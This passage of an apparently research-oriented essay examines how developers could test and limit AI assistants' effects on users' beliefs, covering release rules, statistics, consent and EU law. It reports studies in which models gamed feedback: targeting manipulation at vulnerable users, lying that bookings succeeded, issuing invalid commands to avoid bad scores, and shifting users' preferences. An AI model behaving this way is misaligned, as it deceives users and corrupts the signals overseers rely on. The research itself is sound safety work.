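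This last result is only weakly reassuring, because even if 421 people had used each model, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the share who changed their minds only if that difference was at least about 10 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, both when instructed to manipulate and when simply helping someone decide.

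Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change compared with a non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of people in the baseline group changed their minds, the odds of changing would be 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9, or about 47% of people in the AI group. The company concluded that the model was below its alert threshold, a warning level set below the critical level. The card does not give the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it.

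| Company | Test | Human participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Influence of a model told to manipulate | Yes, before release |
| Google DeepMind | Frequency of manipulative cues | Partly: simulated users, plus transcripts from the experiment |
| OpenAI | Offline evaluations, including sycophancy | No |
| OpenAI | A/B tests of approval and usage | Yes, but no measure of belief |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy in simulated conversations | No |
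| Anthropic | Surveys and logs of Claude users | Yes, after release |

Other recent safety reports cover manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives it about 15 pages, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes independent external testing.

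Google DeepMind's experiment tests whether someone could misuse the model to manipulate people, but not how the default assistant affects users. The default assistant isn't told to manipulate anyone, but it might still make users too certain by agreeing with them. The rules for retesting have a similar gap. Under the framework, a new version of a model needs a full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A change of personality could alter users' beliefs without improving performance, so an update like the one to GPT-4o might not trigger a new assessment.

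### A test for each stage

A developer could cover both gaps by testing the default assistant in stages, running quick tests on every version and slower ones on the versions that matter most.

| Stage | Test | Who takes part | If the result is bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every build | Reply scores | Nobody | Developers fix the model before it goes further |
| Before a major release | Randomized experiment | Paid volunteers | The company delays the release |
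| After release | Regular surveys of a standing panel | Users who opt in | The company corrects or withdraws the update |
| Throughout | Outside access to methods and data | Independent researchers | Researchers can publish errors and objections |

Reply scores can help researchers decide which versions to test on people. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a method for studies of how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, and it would work for beliefs too. Researchers use data from models they have already tested on people to fit an equation that predicts the measured effect from several benchmark scores. They then apply the equation to each new version and run another human trial if the predicted effect passes a limit they set beforehand. They also occasionally spot-check versions that look safe, which is essential because reply scores have often been poor predictors of effects on people.

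The developer also needs to define a major release. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, but concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. So whether an update counts as major shouldn't depend on how important it seems to the people who made it. A better rule would require an experiment whenever the developer changes the reward signals used in training, the assistant's memory or its default personality, and whenever a reply score moves by more than a set amount.

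The experiment could have three arms: the new model, the current one, and a reference model that stays the same from year to year. The reference arm helps detect slow drift, which comparisons with the previous version can miss.

### A rule for passing the test

One possible rule is that the new model may raise extremity by at most 1 point more than the current model does, on a 100-point scale. Because the estimated difference could be too low by chance, the new model passes only if the whole 95% interval is below 1.

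| People per arm | Estimated rise | 95% interval | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 0.4 | −0.5 to 1.3 | Does not pass |
| About 2,900 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.9 | Passes |

The estimates are the same, but the first study leaves open a rise of up to 1.3 points, while the second rules out anything above 0.9 at the 95% level. The interval in the second study is 1.8 times narrower, which takes 1.8², or 3.24, times as many people. (Both intervals assume that people's answers have a standard deviation of about 9.7 points after adjusting for their earlier answers.)

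If developers release a model unless it is significantly worse than the old one, as many would be tempted to do, a smaller study makes a harmful model more likely to pass. With 50 people per arm, a model that raised extremity by 2 points would pass about 82% of the time. Both studies would pass under this rule, because both intervals include zero. Vaccaro and colleagues also argue against treating a non-significant difference as evidence of safety.

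Under the 1-point rule, a developer has a reason to run a large study, since a small one will often block a harmless update.

| True rise in extremity | Chance of passing with 900 per arm | Chance of passing with 2,900 per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 59% | 97% |
| 0.4 points | 26% | 65% |
| 1 point | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With 900 people per arm, an update that changed nothing would fail about four times in ten. The study would need about 2,470 people per arm to give that update a 95% chance of passing. A model exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the size of the study.

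That protection weakens if the developer can repeat the study until the model passes. A model that raises extremity by exactly 1 point has about a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten studies. The developer should therefore register the number of studies in advance and combine the data from all of them. If a first study of 900 per arm is inconclusive, the plan can allow for a larger one, with a slightly stricter standard to offset the extra chance of passing.

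The 1-point limit is a judgment about how much harm is tolerable, and statistics can't determine that. Because an average can hide large changes in a few people, the developer should set a separate limit on the share of users whose beliefs change a lot. It might also set limits for certainty, accuracy and loneliness. If the model has to pass on every measure, adding measures doesn't make a harmful model more likely to pass, but it does make a harmless one more likely to fail by chance, so the developer needs a larger sample to compensate.

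### Cost and delay

A trial with three arms of 900 needs 2,700 people. Prolific has recommended paying participants at least $12 an hour. At that rate, a 20-minute session would cost $4 per person, or $10,800 in total. A month-long trial at $100 per person, the amount the MIT and OpenAI trial paid, would cost $270,000. With 2,900 people per arm, the single session would cost $34,800 and the month-long trial $870,000. The platform's commission, staff time and replacements for people who drop out would add to these costs, but the total would still be small for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

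Time is a more serious objection. Vaccaro and colleagues note that large studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyze, while new models appear much faster. A developer can do most of the planning once and reuse the questions, analysis code and ethical approval for later releases. Each release then requires only recruitment, the conversations and the analysis, which might add days or a couple of weeks to the schedule for a single-conversation study.

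A month-long trial often won't fit between one release and the next. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists four successive versions of Gemini Flash, dated May 19, July 21, August 13 and September 2, 2026. The last two intervals are 23 and 20 days, so a four-week trial of one version would end after the next had appeared. A short experiment before release would detect immediate effects on belief, but effects that build up over weeks would have to be measured later, with the panel.

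The panel could measure several updates together. For example, 6,000 users might agree to take part and answer questions about their beliefs and wellbeing. The company would randomly assign half of them to receive every update as it comes out and the other half to keep their starting version for three months. The difference between the two groups' answers at the end would be the combined effect of all the updates in that period, even if some of those versions were no longer available. The company couldn't tell from this result alone which update was responsible, but it could then test the most likely ones separately.

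People kept on an old version miss improvements, so the company should give any urgent safety fix to both groups and choose a new comparison group each quarter. The company must also keep the old versions running, though this lets it quickly restore one if an update turns out badly.

### Consent, privacy and outside checks

Companies often run A/B tests under their general terms of service, so users may not know they are in one. This is hard to defend when the test might change someone's political views or how much they depend on the product. Panel members should therefore give explicit consent and be able to leave without losing access. They should also be adults, and the consent form should explain what the company will do if someone's answers suggest they are in danger. An ethics committee with outside members, like the one Google DeepMind uses, could review the design before recruitment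 starts.

Asking for consent will make the panel less representative of all users, so the panel gives better evidence of how versions differ than of how many users an update has harmed overall.

Commercial incentives affect every stage. Companies benefit when people enjoy an assistant and use it more, and OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update on the basis of these same signals. A company could also choose topics on which its model does well, compare the model with an unusually bad predecessor, or set a generous limit after seeing the results. Publishing the rule before the experiment prevents the company from setting the limit afterwards. An outside body could prevent it from choosing favorable topics by drawing them at random from a large public list after the developer has finished training the model.

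A provision in Google DeepMind's framework shows why the comparison matters. When a model has reached a critical level for misuse, the company may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because releasing one more would then add little risk. If companies applied the same reasoning to effects on belief, each could justify a sycophantic assistant by pointing to the others. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomes several changes in the April version but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

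Outside researchers can already test replies, and their results can give a different impression from a company's own report. External testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and Google DeepMind reports that few of the replies were overtly harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that the same model complied with almost all requests to persuade someone of an extreme position, including requests about mass murder. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone on plainly harmful topics. Both results for Gemini could be correct, because the two tests used different prompts and definitions of failure, but neither test measured whether the replies would persuade anyone.

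Researchers can also repeat some experiments on people. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that Google DeepMind had released all the materials needed to run its manipulation studies. But outsiders lack data on a company's own users. To check a release decision, they would need to know the group each participant was assigned to, their answers before and after, and who dropped out. They would also need the analysis code, since the correction to the debunking paper showed that errors in a widely read study can go unnoticed for two years.

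Researchers wouldn't usually need the conversations, which are the most private part of the data. A company could replace each transcript with labels for the behaviors it contains and let researchers analyze the data on a secure system without downloading it. Removing names alone wouldn't protect users enough, because a person's age, town, job and opinions can together identify them. For the few questions that require full text, the company could ask users for separate permission.

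Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes could hold confidential preregistrations and review the methods before data collection begins. This would suit release experiments well, because the company could keep its unreleased model secret while the institute held a dated copy of the rule, the topics and the sample size. The institute would then know if the company released a model that had failed.

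### Are companies judging their users' politics?

A release rule that limits how extreme users' views become applies equally to people on the left and the right, and it doesn't require the company to decide who is correct. This partly answers people who will object that a company shouldn't block a model because of what its users come to believe. For settled facts, the rule should instead limit how much less accurate users' beliefs become.

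An extremity limit can also miss a political slant. If a model moved everyone's support for a tax from 55 to 45, extremity would stay at 5 points from the midpoint, even though users would have switched from supporting the tax to opposing it. The developer could also limit the average shift, by the same amount in both directions, and publish separate results for people who started on each side. If a shift exceeded the limit, people with different political views would review the transcripts, since the company's own staff may not notice a slant they share.

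The company should be able to measure a model's effect on users' beliefs without building a political profile of each customer. It can ask volunteers about randomly chosen topics and store the answers separately from their accounts. In the European Union, data protection law treats political opinions as a special category of personal data, which companies generally can't process without explicit consent or another specific legal basis.

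### What European rules require

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always assess for their most advanced models. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasizes influence that occurs over several turns of conversation and that people can't easily detect.

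Companies that sign the code agree to work out how such harm could occur, evaluate the model, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and reduce any risk above it. They report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office around the time of release and keep monitoring the model afterwards. They must also use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they meet the corresponding duties in the EU's AI Act.

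The code asks for state-of-the-art evaluations and lists studies with human participants as one option, alongside benchmarks, simulations and adversarial testing. It does not require a randomized experiment on users' beliefs. A company could argue that automated tests are enough, but that argument is harder to sustain because scores on a model's replies are only weakly linked to its effects on people. The company could also argue that ordinary sycophancy is not "strategic" and so falls outside the definition.

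The AI Act separately bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It is less clear whether unintended flattery that a model learned in training counts as a purposefully manipulative technique. If it does, measurements of what users believed and did would be important evidence of whether the system had distorted their behavior.

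## Using measured effects as a training target

A developer that can measure how an assistant changes users' beliefs could also train the assistant to produce the changes the developer wants. Measuring alone doesn't alter the model, but training on the measurement makes any behavior that raises the score more common, including behavior that helps no one. A measure that works well for evaluating a model can therefore be a poor training target.

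Meta used one measure both to evaluate its chatbot and to train it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a program to predict whether users of the company's chatbot would put a heart on a reply, which they did for about one message in 1,000. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts. With so few versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still a strong correlation. The team then added the prediction to the rewards used in training and tested the results on real users.

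| Weight on hearts in training | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn for no reason. If the extra goodbyes got hearts at the usual rate, they account for only about 2 points of the 28% rise. Most of the rise probably came from a warmer tone, which is harder to recognize as a fault.

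### Changing the answer instead of the situation

A reward based on users' later lives could go wrong in a similar way to one based on hearts, which measure approval. In an invented example, a developer asks job seekers to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10 a month after they talk to an assistant.

1. The assistant's replies vary. Some push people to rewrite a weak application, and others tell them that hardly anyone finds work in this market.
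2. The push gets one person in five a job, which raises that person's rating by 4 points. The average gain is 0.8.
3. The discouraging reply gets nobody a job, but it lowers expectations, and almost everyone's rating rises by 1 point.
4. Training makes the replies that preceded higher ratings more common, so the assistant discourages more people.

Nobody told the assistant to lower users' expectations, and the users answer honestly. Lower expectations can even be good for someone whose situation can't improve. Asking whether people had found a job would distinguish that person from someone who gave up too early, which the rating can't do.

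In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained models with a reward of this kind, using simulated users. A language model played people with problems such as academic stress and updated a mood score after each reply. The score at the end of the conversation was the reward. The best version's benchmark score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. It praised users and expressed empathy more often, but still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues count this as success, and a model judge also rated the trained versions better at proposing solutions. But the simulation stopped when the conversation ended, so the reward could not favor advice that helps a week later.

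Rewarding accurate beliefs avoids some of these problems, because a claim is true or false whatever the user feels about it. But the reward doesn't depend on how the assistant changes the belief. Suppose a user is 50% sure of a claim, and the evidence makes it 90% likely. A fair explanation moves the user to 70%, for an expected Brier score of 0.13 (lower is better). Insisting that no sensible person doubts the claim moves the user to 90%, for a score of 0.09. If only 60% of such claims were true, pressing the user to 90% would give a score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for staying at 50%. So the reward discourages overclaiming but favors pressure whenever the assistant is right. An assistant that learned to press its conclusions might also do so on questions with no answer key, such as whether a tax is fair.

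*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of this idea. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer after reading the model's text. The model learned to write sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence that...". When people used its text to answer trivia questions, their confidence matched their accuracy better than when they used text from a model trained only to be factual, and they were about as accurate. But Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the test could not show whether the reward encourages a model to pressure readers whose existing beliefs conflict with its answer.

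### Preferences that an assistant can influence

The job seekers' ratings rose because the assistant changed the standard by which they judged their lives. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function. In their model, the reward for an action depends on θ, the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the assistant's actions can change θ.

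In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has learned in training that people are more satisfied when it soothes their health worries than when it nags them. It soothes hers, and she goes back to fast food. She is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

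In another example, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first exposure at −100, but once converted he rates each later exposure at +100, so the total is positive from the third round on. An assistant rewarded for the rating Bob gives in each round will convert him if it plans over three or more rounds.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which of a person's preferences count. Judging by the person's final preferences is closest to rewarding a later survey answer, and it makes converting Bob worthwhile even in a single round. Judging by initial preferences can trap people in views they would have outgrown. A stricter rule allows influence only if every set of preferences the person could come to have would favor it over the assistant doing nothing. This often leaves doing nothing as the only option. None of the eight avoids both bad influence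 and excessive caution.

Asking users later doesn't solve the problem either. A longer delay exposes tricks that people come to regret, such as clickbait, but it also lets training reward influence that works slowly. All of these results are theoretical and use invented numbers, so they show that the incentive can exist, but not how strong it is in a real assistant.

Later work has looked for limits instead of a perfect objective. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one cap on how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline in total, and another on how far it may move them in one step. The baseline is what the person would have come to want under some reference system. A randomized experiment can estimate the average departure from this baseline, but not any one person's. A cap would also restrict changes that people welcome, such as a new interest in music. *AI Value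 Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to whole populations.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from thumbs-up ratings when some users reward bad behavior (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The team repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on ratings from simulated users.

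When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use in users who wanted permission for it, and claimed that failed travel bookings had succeeded. The team then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations exploitable, by giving them backgrounds that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

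Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the targeting, probably because their prompts lacked the cues that trigger it. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop it, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before each training round helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about failures and started talking people out of traveling.

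Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable, so their results show that training can teach models to exploit such feedback, but not how often this will happen. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used more ordinary goals, training two small models to win sales, votes or social media engagement from simulated audiences. Harmful content such as false product claims or disinformation became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Some of the increases were tiny in absolute terms, such as one model's rate of misrepresenting products, which rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The other model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In a check with real people, participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

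Training on real users has so far produced milder ways of gaming the reward. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding assistant that Cursor retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. The training data left out attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

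The first trick has a close parallel in user surveys. If the developer leaves out people who don't answer a follow-up, training rewards the assistant for anything that makes dissatisfied users less likely to reply, so it can learn to cause attrition.

### Hindsight feedback

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delayed feedback until the consequences of a decision were visible. Their chatbot advised shoppers who could not see the features of three products. In one version of the training, a simulated shopper rated the advice immediately after choosing a product. In the other, the shopper first learned whether the product met their requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television.

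All the training feedback was simulated, but the team then tested both models with 200 real participants. Utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Ratings were out of 5.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
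| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Ratings taken before the outcome would not have shown that one model was misleading people. This is good evidence for delaying feedback, but the test was narrow. It used ten scenarios, and the researchers assigned the requirements and generated the replies in advance.

The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. Praising a television, for example, doesn't raise its resolution. Liang and colleagues' theory also holds the shopper's preferences fixed, an assumption that Carroll and colleagues drop. If preferences can change, hindsight removes the reward for false promises but not for lowering someone's standards, because a job seeker who has come to expect little will still give a high rating a month later.

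### The arguments for and against outcome training

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing. Its best argument is that assistants are already trained on a flawed target, users' immediate approval. Training on approval also affects users' lives, as the GPT-4o update suggested, and developers seldom check how. The paper gives the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeated over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the relationship, and no rating of a single reply would penalize that.

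Anderson and colleagues also respond to the objection that such a mode would be paternalistic. They argue that users would choose it, see the reasons for any pushback and be free to overrule it. This weakens the objection, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

Long-term outcomes are hard to train on because they contain little information about any one reply. If two versions of an assistant differ by 0.1 standard deviations in their effect on wellbeing, the version someone used accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in wellbeing between people. The rest comes from health, work, family and chance. Averaging over many users reduces random noise but doesn't remove biases such as lowered expectations, so more data would more reliably teach the model to lower users' expectations.

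The more serious objection is that a measure stops being a reliable check once a developer trains on it, an instance of Goodhart's law. If a developer trains on a wellbeing survey and scores rise, the developer can't tell from the survey whether users are better off or the assistant has learned to change their answers. In a related problem, training for persuasion made some models less accurate as well as more persuasive.

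The case for training an assistant on measured outcomes is strongest when the outcome is a fact that the conversation can't change, such as whether a product met a requirement. It is weakest for satisfaction, loneliness and political belief, because these are measured by asking users, and the conversation can change their answers.

### Keeping people as a held-out check

A middle course is to train on specified behaviors and use the human outcome only for evaluation. In the case of the father who asked about sugar, the developer would reward the assistant for mentioning the strongest evidence against a user's guess, which a grader can check by reading the reply. The developer would then randomly assign new parents to the old and new versions and measure their certainty. If the new version mentions the trials but parents who use it become just as certain as those who use the old one, either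 the behavior was the wrong target or the model puts the evidence in its last sentence, where it is easily missed.

Anderson and colleagues suggest behaviors of this kind, such as keeping emotional support separate from endorsement. They also recommend using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them. They do not test this order.

A model can also game specified behaviors, as the booking assistant did when it got around its filter. The middle course has the advantage of never rewarding the model for users' answers, so training gives it no direct incentive to distort them, though this protection has limits.

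Choosing among versions is a weak form of training on the measure. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions on 900 people each, and answers have the standard deviation of 9.7 points assumed in the release rule. The best version will look about 0.5 points better than the average by luck alone. The developer should retest the winner on new people before concluding that it is better.

Averages can also miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found, since a harmful shift of 20 points in 2% of users moves the average by only 0.4 points. The developer could recruit more people who depend heavily on the assistant, with consent and safeguards. It could also send the model identical requests from simulated users with different backgrounds and compare the advice.

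For outcomes that depend on a person's standards, the developer can ask about their goals before the first conversation. Alice's later satisfaction would then count as a success only if her diet had also improved by the standard she set at the start. If the two measures differ, someone should read the transcripts, because she may have changed her mind for good reasons and the scores can't show whether she did.

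If a developer trains on an outcome, its release tests will need a different measure of that outcome. For the job seekers, that could be a record of whether they found work.
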